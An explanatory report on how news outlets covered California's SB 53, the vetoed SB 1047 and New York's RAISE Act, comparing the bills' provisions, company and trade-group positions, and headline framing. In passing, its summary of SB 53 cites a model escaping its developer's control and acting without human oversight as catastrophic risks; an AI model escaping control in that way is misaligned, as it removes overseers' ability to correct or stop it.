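# News coverage of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

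## What the two laws require, and how to compare coverage

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the first US state laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models, which both laws define by the computing power used to train them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19. Both laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

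Reporters wrote about the two laws with a stricter bill in mind, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed exactly a year before he signed SB 53. The two California bills allow a rough natural comparison because they had the same author and went to the same governor, but SB 1047 relied on safety duties and liability, while SB 53 relies on disclosure. If the press treated the later bill more calmly, its design may be part of the reason. Testing that, or checking whether reporters described the laws correctly, requires knowing what was in the bills.

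### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, which passed both houses at the end of August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care that their models would not cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. Developers also had to be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation hurt people or property, or threatened public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's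 training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

The bill divided both the industry and the Democratic Party. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several industry associations opposed it. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they wanted the bill to regulate harmful uses of models rather than their development, and that OpenAI also considered national security risks a federal matter. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the shutdown rule would discourage people from building on openly released models. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, two prominent California Democrats in Congress, also criticized the bill. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, as did the AI company Anthropic, with some reservations, after legislators had adopted some of its amendments.

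Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that looking only at size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", since small specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He did not deny the danger, and he acknowledged that California might have to act without the federal government.

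SB 53 only partly repaired these faults. It also selects models by training compute, at the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it made a larger change to what developers have to do.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study how the state should approach frontier models. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a response to the group's report and includes a joint statement of approval from the group's three leaders, one of whom is Li.

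California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The company must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it determines whether a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, how it responds if so, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

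California prescribes the subjects that a company's framework must cover, but the company decides what to write about them. Reporting that the state now makes companies meet a safety standard overstates the law, because each company sets its own standard and faces a penalty if it departs from it. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework.

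Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. For example, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The public cannot read the reports because the law exempts them from the state's public records act. The law instead provides for an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027.

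SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The new protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a limit that short news items can easily omit. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can seek them, and only from large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

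An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the provisions legislators gave up to address opponents' concerns, including independent audits starting in 2030 and a $100 million revenue threshold.

### Two versions of the RAISE Act

New York is harder to report on because two rather different texts are called the RAISE Act. The State Senate passed one version on June 12, 2025, as its sponsor announced in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025). That version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), based coverage on spending rather than revenue. It applied to any developer that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models, so it could cover a young company that had earned little. The bill also covered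 smaller models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if that step cost more than $5 million.

Covered developers had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours. They also could not release a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. This rule appeared under the heading "Transparency requirements", but it is a safety standard for release, much like one in SB 1047. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's fines of 10 and 30 percent of training cost would have come to the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train, the bottom of that bill's range.

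Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December on condition that legislators pass a chapter amendment, New York's term for changes that the governor and legislature agree on at signing and enact in the next session. Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

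The amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the June text with a new one, much of it word for word from SB 53. It dropped the release ban. Coverage now depends on the $500 million revenue line, and fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will make rules and charge developers fees to fund its work, and it bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with that office.

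The final text kept the 72-hour deadline, which the sponsor's side emphasized. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists it among the law's additional protections, comparing it with California's 15 days. But the events that must be reported changed, which a story that mentions only the deadline would miss. Under the June text, theft of model weights was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of a raised risk of critical harm. Under the final text, as in California, it is reportable only if someone has been hurt.

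The table follows the texts of the four bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as agreed (signed March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute; some fine-tuned models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute; some distilled models | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Anyone who trains such a model | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with over $100 million in total training compute costs | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
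| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes, contractors included | Yes, for staff who handle safety-incident risk | No | No |
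| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; also damages | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | Replaced by the agreed text | January 1, 2027 |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a research paper, calls the California and New York laws "transparency-centered". That description fits SB 53 and the agreed version of the RAISE Act. The June version of the RAISE Act combined transparency requirements with a release standard, so stories about it from the summer and autumn of 2025 are weak evidence of how the press treats laws that only require disclosure.

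Even specialists had trouble with the New York texts. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* defines critical harm as serious harm to 100 million people, although the bill set the threshold at 100, and describes an independent review that the passed bill does not contain. The lawyers Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues wrote *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* before the final wording existed and openly relied on reports of the deal. Their summary combines the new fines with the old distillation clause, which the final text dropped. Reporters writing in December 2025 had no better text to work from, so it would be unfair to judge their stories against wording that appeared in January.

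### Frames and four signs

Stories that get the provisions right can still differ in their angle, which media researchers call a frame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", and so to promote one view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. The quotation is from the extract in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*. In a news story, the frame shows in what the reporter puts first, which words they use and whom they quote.

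Politicians give reporters ready-made frames. State Senator Andrew Gounardes greeted the passage of the RAISE Act by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt, which presents the bill as ordinary product safety. Newsom's office put California's leadership in AI in the title of its announcement and "innovation" in the first lines. A conflict frame presents an event mainly as a fight between sides, with winners and losers. Reporters could write about the same veto as Silicon Valley beating Wiener, or they could explain what happens to the shutdown rule, and every sentence in both stories could be accurate.

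"Calmer" coverage is more even in tone, while "less polarized" coverage diverges less along political lines. A technology site can be heated without being partisan, and two newspapers can disagree politically in even prose. Four signs help to judge both tone and polarization, though each misses some things.

The wording of headlines and first paragraphs is the easiest evidence to collect. On the SB 1047 veto, the Los Angeles Times headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) presented the industry as united against the bill, whereas Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that it was divided, with Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously in favor. Headlines are poor evidence about reporters, though, since editors often write them and may change them after publication. A strong word can also be accurate, as "controversial" was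 for SB 1047, which Kohler thought had stirred more controversy than any other state effort on AI. An article with a mild opening may still get the law wrong.

Whom a story quotes, and in what order, also matters because many readers stop early and the first person quoted tends to frame the quotes that follow. Counting supporters and opponents can mislead, since one of each looks balanced even if nearly all developers have accepted the bill or nearly all are fighting it. Companies may also decline to comment and let a trade association speak for them, and then a count shows an industry objection but not which companies object.

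The obvious test for polarization is whether left-leaning and right-leaning outlets describe the same law differently. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) describes the findings on whether an outlet's politics shapes its framing of AI as mixed, so earlier research gives no firm expectation. The test can also miss disagreement within a party. Pelosi and Wiener, both Democrats, took opposite sides on SB 1047, so left and right outlets could have described that bill similarly even though Democrats were divided over it. Wire stories make outlets look more alike than they are, since papers of every leaning print them, and an outlet that ignored the law leaves no description to compare.

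The number of stories is probably the least reliable sign by itself. Few stories may mean that nobody was angry or that nobody was interested. Several studies cited in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* found news coverage of AI rising sharply, so a bill from 2025 could easily draw more articles than one from 2024 and still take up a smaller share of the AI news. Reprints also inflate the totals. Levi and colleagues point out that Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Some of the stories that mention the act that month are mainly about preemption, federal action to override state law, but a simple count would include them as coverage of the act.

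## Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and the reporting of company positions

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, four days before the legislature was due to adjourn. It was the first large AI developer to back the bill publicly. OpenAI, Google and Meta had taken no formal position, so until then reporters had mostly trade associations to quote for the industry's view. After the endorsement, an accurate story about the industry had to distinguish Anthropic from the trade associations and from the companies that had taken no formal position.

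### How reporters told the endorsement

Anthropic (2025) wrote in its announcement that it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork of state regulations", but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Washington. It said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. It also argued that without a law, labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, whereas SB 53 would put the same duty on all of them.

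Anthropic had therefore said openly that the bill would change little for the company and would bind its competitors. Reporters could raise the question of self-interest from the company's own text, without relying on a critic.

The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED opened with Anthropic backing "landmark" legislation a year after Newsom's veto. It explained the main requirements, then called the endorsement a big win for Wiener, the bill's author, and suggested that it might help persuade Newsom. Most of the rest came from an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said that Anthropic "actually already does" the safety testing and disclosure in the bill, and that other large companies could do the same, since Anthropic was growing fast and making a profit. KQED's listeners therefore heard about the overlap between the bill and Anthropic's practice as a reassurance.

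Amodei also raised the commercial question himself. He said he liked the bill's distinction between large and small companies because "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." KQED did not follow this up. The story quotes only Amodei, another Anthropic founder and Wiener. It mentions that large business and tech groups still opposed the bill but doesn't name them or give their reasons. By the criteria set out earlier, the story's tone is calm but its sourcing is lopsided.

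The KQED reporter should have commented on two quotes that seem to conflict. Wiener said it could be hard to tell where many AI companies would stand on safety, but "Never Anthropic". A few paragraphs earlier, Amodei had said that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. In its 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic said only that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", Pluribus News reported.

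TechCrunch, a technology news site, opened by presenting the endorsement as a rare win for the bill while two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, were lobbying against it. It also explained that the leading labs already had safety policies of the kind the bill required, but that only the labs themselves enforced them. In the trade press, Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* made the overlap between the bill's requirements and the labs' existing policies its first key point.

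Several outlets reported that the bill largely wrote existing practice into law, though they interpreted this differently. The phrase "existing practice" can wrongly suggest that the law does nothing, although a large developer that breaks its own published framework would now risk a penalty. It can also wrongly suggest that the practice was uniform. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer a few days before the endorsement, was more careful, noting that most of the companies already published such documents, "albeit inconsistently".

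KQED was less exact on whistleblowers. It reported that the bill would protect them at AI companies "of any size", but the bill, as amended on September 5, covered only safety staff at developers of frontier models. The reporter may have relied on the bill's supporters, since Wiener gave a similarly broad description at a hearing three days later.

### Companies that stayed silent

Company positions were easier to report in 2024, when Google, OpenAI and Meta "inveighed against" SB 1047, in the words of Pluribus News, and reporters could quote them. In July 2025 Wiener wrote to all three asking for their views on SB 53, according to the nonprofit Project Liberty, which found that most industry executives stayed neutral in public.

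The best public record of organizations' positions on the bill is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that legislative staff wrote for a hearing on September 11. It lists more than 50 supporters, though the advocacy group Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, appears under three names. Anthropic is the only frontier model developer among them. Five groups opposed the bill outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. Another four were "oppose unless amended", including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed under any position.

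A group that takes an "oppose unless amended" position offers to drop its opposition if it gets particular changes, so a story that says only that the group opposes the bill overstates the disagreement. At the hearing, the California Chamber's representative spoke for under a minute, mostly to thank Wiener and the committee's staff. According to the analysis, some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

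A company can let a trade association object to a bill on its behalf. Google and Meta both belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which signed a joint letter of objections with the Chamber and TechNet. Neither company had to sign an objection itself, answer a reporter's questions about it or explain why it was resisting a bill close to its own stated practice. But membership does not prove that either company wrote or approved the letter, since an association's members may disagree with one another and some may pay little attention to a given bill.

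A reporter could have written that Google had taken no position on SB 53 but belonged to a trade group that opposed the bill unless lawmakers changed it. Writing only that Google had taken no position would have been true but incomplete, and writing that Google opposed the bill would have been a guess. KQED mentioned business and tech groups but gave readers no way to connect them to the companies.

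According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position, a question missing from most stories. He said he could not speak for them, and repeated this when she pointed out that he had met with them. The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1.

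Transformer came closest to an answer. It reported that opponents were making their case mostly in Wiener's office and no longer in op-eds, complaining of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. This explains how a bill could face lobbying yet look uncontroversial in the press. But the newsletter attributed the claim only to what "we're told" and did not name the companies that had visited, so readers could not tell whether Google or Meta was among them. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) likewise reported in its opening that Wiener was negotiating with "tech opponents", but did not name them there.

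The lack of names mattered because the industry disagreed about the bill's focus on large companies, so any story that gave "the industry" a single view on this point would have misrepresented someone. The joint letter objected to the focus, arguing that small developers could also build dangerous models and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic praised it as a fair exemption for startups, and OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to keep exempting smaller developers.

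### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI was the hardest company to classify. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had sent Newsom a letter on August 11, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), which does not mention SB 53. In it, he asks California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they have signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or entered a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already committed to working with the federal government on testing, so under its own proposal it would have satisfied the state's rules almost at once.

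The letter also warns against a "liability regime" that might drive small developers out of California, although SB 53 did not contain one. The next day, OpenAI (2025) made the case more sharply to the public in a post on its website. The post opens with the danger of a "patchwork", a word the letter does not use, and compares state regulation to an obstacle in the Space Race. Anthropic also used the word "patchwork" a month later, but endorsed the bill.

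The trade site PYMNTS quoted the letter at length and neutrally described its proposal as treating companies that sign the European code as "presumptively compliant". Transformer described the proposal as a free pass to ignore California's rules, and supported this by quoting Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who suspected that OpenAI simply wanted fewer bills. Transformer did not mention that Brundage had previously worked on policy at OpenAI. Readers would have wanted to know this, since it could make his view seem better informed or biased.

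Both descriptions fit the letter. PYMNTS describes the mechanism, while Transformer's version is accurate only if the European and federal commitments are looser than California's requirements. Transformer partly supported this by pointing out that the European code does not require companies to publish their safety frameworks in full. OpenAI took no position on the bill but asked the governor for a way around the bill's main duties, so neither "OpenAI opposes SB 53" nor "OpenAI is neutral" would have been a good summary.

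| | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 before the signing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified support after amendments | Support |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No registered position; asked that European or federal commitments count as compliance |
| Google | Opposed | No registered position |
| Meta | Opposed | No registered position |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |
| California Chamber of Commerce, Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |

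OpenAI and Meta commented on the finished law only when Newsom signed it. OpenAI has since become more supportive. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the same executive credits the California and New York laws with moving the country toward a common baseline, but this later praise is not evidence of what the company wanted in the summer of 2025.

### The audits

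The committee had itself added the audit requirement on July 16. Its earlier analysis, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), explains that from 2030 an outside auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer was following its own safety protocol. The delay was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The audits would not have assessed the protocol's quality, but they would have given the public a check on compliance that did not depend on the company's word.

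Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) focused on the addition. Its opening mentions mandatory audits without the 2030 date, which makes them sound more immediate than they were. The article also quotes the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, saying that companies would define their own protocols.

The audit requirement stayed in the bill for about six weeks. Transformer reported that lawmakers removed it at the end of August and raised the revenue threshold for large developers to $500 million at the same time. More cuts followed on September 5. The committee's list of concessions also includes lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing whistleblower protection for contractors. Transformer's article still described contractors as protected, which was correct at the time but soon out of date.

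Transformer gave the most attention to the removal of audits from the bill. Newsom's expert group had recommended "trust but verify", and the newsletter judged that the bill now offered more trust than verification, because catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Transformer's weekly edition, *SB 53 might actually pass*, listed the lost audits among the reasons the bill fell short of what many people wanted. TechCrunch also reported the removal in its story on the endorsement, and noted that tech companies had fought such audits before.

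KQED correctly reported that lawmakers had narrowed the bill the week before "to apply only to large AI programs", but it did not mention the removal of the audits, the change that most weakened enforcement. The omission mattered particularly in a story about the endorsement, because Anthropic announced its support after the audits had been removed. The company credited the bill with putting "trust but verify" into practice and did not ask for the audits back in its list of future improvements. Anthropic may well have endorsed the July version, which still included the audits, but readers who relied on KQED would not have known to ask whether it would have.

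The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that had backed SB 1047, also did not mention the change. Its article *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 and describes its provisions in detail, but compares it only with that 2024 bill. The article also dates the passage to September 17, but LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows the Senate's final vote on September 13, by 29 to 8.

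### Two readings of the endorsement

Supporters could reasonably take the endorsement as evidence that the bill was workable. Anthropic is one of the few companies subject to the bill's strictest duties, it knew what publishing the required documents involved, and it was willing to accept penalties for breaking its own commitments. It had also given qualified support to the stricter SB 1047, so its support for regulation was not limited to milder bills. In its announcement, Anthropic asked for more than the bill contained, including more detail about safety tests and a power for regulators to update the rules.

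On the less flattering reading, a leading company helped set the legal minimum at what it was already doing. Such a law requires little change from that company, makes slower rivals catch up, and may reduce the pressure for stricter rules. Anthropic's complaint about the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill and its silence about the audits both fit this reading.

The two readings are compatible, since a rule can be workable because a company already follows it. The endorsement is therefore good evidence that a large developer could comply with SB 53, but weak evidence that the law would make developers behave more safely. Companies with weaker practices would be a better test of that. In the week before the endorsement, Transformer noted that Elon Musk's company xAI had published a new safety framework, which the founder of the watchdog AI Lab Watch called "dreadful".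 SB 53 lets companies set their own standards, so it would not in itself require a better framework.

The suspicion became a public quarrel in October, after Newsom had signed the bill. Jack Clark, an Anthropic founder, published an essay about his fear of what AI systems were becoming. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X on October 14 that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was damaging startups.

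Amodei answered a week later in a long statement. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers. He repeated that the company preferred a national standard.

The bill's text mostly supports Amodei on startups, although "exempted" is a little too strong. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. That is a light burden, and few startups can afford to train a model large enough to fall under it. A month earlier, the trade associations had objected that the bill let small developers off, which is the opposite of Sacks's complaint. Readers would have learned more from a news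 story that compared the two complaints than from more quotes from Sacks and Amodei.

The exemption does not settle the broader charge that Anthropic wanted a law matched to its own habits, but the evidence for that charge is thinner than Sacks implied. The committee attributed the cuts to opponents' concerns, and Adam Billen of Encode testified that the last round came out of negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested parties. Neither named Anthropic as the source. KQED's story on the endorsement links to a subscriber-only Politico report on the September changes, and the title in that link credits them to "apparent input from OpenAI" and others. KQED's own text does not mention OpenAI's role. Reporters concerned that companies were shaping their own rules had at least as much reason to question OpenAI, which had endorsed nothing, as to question Anthropic.

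## Newsom's signature on SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and many newsrooms published stories within hours. They could all draw on the governor's press release, statements from companies and trade groups, and legislative analyses listing the bill's supporters and opponents. Even so, readers of different outlets could get opposite ideas about which companies had fought the law and how much it required of them.

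Headlines about the signing emphasized different aspects of the law. AP's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025) and The Verge's *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California* both used the word "landmark", but AP emphasized safety and The Verge transparency. The New York Times called the law "major" in *California’s Gavin Newsom Signs Major AI Safety Law* (2025) on its website and "sweeping" in the syndicated *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025). POLITICO Pro's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* and Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) emphasized novelty. Gutierrez's *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* in the Los Angeles Times and NBC News' *California bill regulating top AI companies signed into law* were milder. KQED's *Newsom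 Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* included a judgment about whom the law suited.

Some outlets also revised their stories during the day. An early version of Politico's story, reposted by the blog meetrajeshwar (2025), quotes Anthropic and Meta. *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, from Becker's Hospital Review, summarizes a fuller version that adds OpenAI and two critics. The table uses the early version of Politico's story and the syndicated copies of the New York Times and Los Angeles Times stories.

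| Outlet | First claim | Words for the law | Quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | The law aims to stop people using AI for catastrophes such as "building a bioweapon or shutting down a bank system" | Landmark; first-in-the-nation | Newsom, Wiener, Jack Clark of Anthropic |
| The New York Times | The rules are among the strongest in the nation | Sweeping; major | Wiener, David Grossman of the Consumer Technology Association |
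| Politico | Major AI companies must reveal their safety protocols, which ends a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta | First-in-the-nation | Newsom, Wiener, Clark, Christopher Sgro of Meta |
| Los Angeles Times | Large AI companies face new transparency measures | Transparency | Newsom, Wiener, the Chamber of Progress |
| NBC News | Newsom has signed the act, the first of its kind in the country | First of its kind | Newsom, Wiener, Clark, Jamie Radice of OpenAI, Brian Rice of Meta |
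| The Verge | A bill that divided AI companies is now law | Landmark; transparency | The governor's release, Chris Lehane's August letter for OpenAI |
| KQED | Large developers must be open about how they prevent catastrophes | Transparency; tailored | Newsom, Wiener, Clark, Meta, Sneha Revanur of Encode, Ahmad Thomas of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
| Bloomberg Law | Developers of advanced models must disclose their safety protocols | First-in-the-nation; disclosure | Nobody in the opening paragraphs |

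All the critics quoted in these stories, whether they opposed the law itself or California's approach, thought the state was asking too much of companies. The view that it asked too little appeared elsewhere. Nolan's *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (2025), in Fortune, reported Miles Brundage's opinion that the law was a step forward but needed "actual transparency", stronger minimum thresholds for risk and rigorous outside evaluations. It also mentioned that Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI, which Transformer had left out.

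### The governor's words

Newsom's statement described the law as a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. Its key sentence, "This legislation strikes that balance", appears in stories by AP, Politico, NBC News, KQED, The Hill and Nolan, and in Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (2025) for Tech Policy Press. Gutierrez paraphrased it and added a sharper remark, that the state had worked with AI companies without "submitting to industry". The New York Times is unusual among the general news outlets in not quoting Newsom in its syndicated text, although Wiener makes a similar point there about innovation and safety.

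In the release from the governor's office, Newsom praises California for enacting "first-in-the-nation" legislation, but Politico and the Los Angeles Times both quote him as saying "first-in-the-national". The two newsrooms are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so both probably pasted the quote from an early copy of the statement.

The word "guardrails" came from Wiener, who called for "commonsense guardrails" in a statement that the release reproduced, and from the governor's staff, who used the same phrase in the release's first paragraph. Politico, NBC News, KQED and Tech Policy Press quoted Wiener's version, and the Los Angeles Times used it twice. Reporters then used the word in their own prose. KQED wrote under its headline that the bill "aims to put safety guardrails on AI development", and the legal news service Law360 headlined Konnath's story (2025) *Newsom Signs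 AI Law Requiring Guardrails, More Disclosures*.

Reporters had good reason to quote Newsom on the day he signed the law, and quotation marks make clear that the opinion is his. But "balance" is hard to check, and readers can easily agree with it. A politician can use the word for any compromise between two groups, even one that favors one side. KQED's headline suggests that this compromise favored the industry, but the story includes Newsom's claim in its second paragraph and never addresses the conflict between that claim and the headline.

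The release from the governor's office also said that California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. Nolan and NBC News reasonably used the figure to argue that the law would matter worldwide. One version of AP's story incorrectly reported that the 32 companies "will have to follow the requirements". SB 53 covers only developers of frontier models, so being based in California is not enough to bring a company under the law. AP itself named only four California companies as the main makers of such systems.

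The bylined version replaces the number with "Many of the world's top AI companies", a weaker claim that still makes the law sound broader than it is. It is probably the later version, since it quotes Clark's statement from the day of the signing, while the other quotes Anthropic's announcement from three weeks before. The version with the number stayed online at an investment site that had republished it, so AP's revisions do not necessarily reach every outlet that prints its stories.

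The Verge quoted the summary in the office's release of the framework that companies must publish, which mentions only how a company has incorporated national, international and industry standards. It warned that such industry frameworks can amount to guidelines with few or no penalties. But the summary covers only one of the ten subjects that the law lists, and a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. The Verge was right to be suspicious of voluntary commitments, but readers could easily have concluded that SB 53 left those commitments voluntary.

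### Bioweapons, or a war with the states

AP opens by saying that the law aims to prevent people from using AI to build a bioweapon or shut down a bank system, and doesn't mention the requirement to publish safety protocols until the fourth paragraph. This order explains why legislators cared about the subject, but it also suggests that the law forbids such uses, when it mainly requires developers to explain how they guard against them.

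The bioweapon example matches the law, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The bank example fits less well, because the definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack on a bank in which a criminal directed the model step by step would therefore seem to fall outside that clause. SB 53 treats a dangerous tool differently from a system acting by itself, and AP's phrase about "people using" models blurs that difference.

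The New York Times devoted the first four paragraphs of its story to the law and Wiener's case for it, and the remaining four to the industry's fight with the states. The second half opened with a prediction that the law "will escalate the tech industry's war against states" that regulate AI. The newspaper then reported that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned about the burden of state rules, and that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged $200 million to super PACs. The story ended with Grossman calling the law a slippery slope, with New York and Texas to follow.

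Even if all of those statements are true, readers can't learn from them what the companies thought of SB 53, because the warnings concerned state legislation in general. The syndicated text does not mention Anthropic's endorsement, the veto of SB 1047, or Meta's and OpenAI's approving statements about the new law. A reader would reasonably assume that all four companies had fought SB 53.

Politico also framed the story as a conflict, but its opening describes the signing as "the end of a lobbying battle", while The New York Times expected the conflict to grow. Politico was referring to the fight over this bill, which was finished, at least in Sacramento, and the Times to the continuing argument over whether states should regulate AI developers. Politico also treated the signing as a personal success for two ambitious politicians: Wiener, who had filed to run for Pelosi's seat in Congress,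 and Newsom, a likely presidential contender who could use the law to set himself apart from Trump.

Several other outlets placed the law in the same dispute with Washington. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) noted in its first lines that the Trump administration and leading Republicans wanted states to pause their AI rules. AP mentioned a failed Republican attempt in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years. These stories make SB 53 look partisan more because Republicans opposed state AI laws in general than because anyone objected to its contents. NBC News, however, reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed mandatory federal evaluations of advanced AI systems that same morning.

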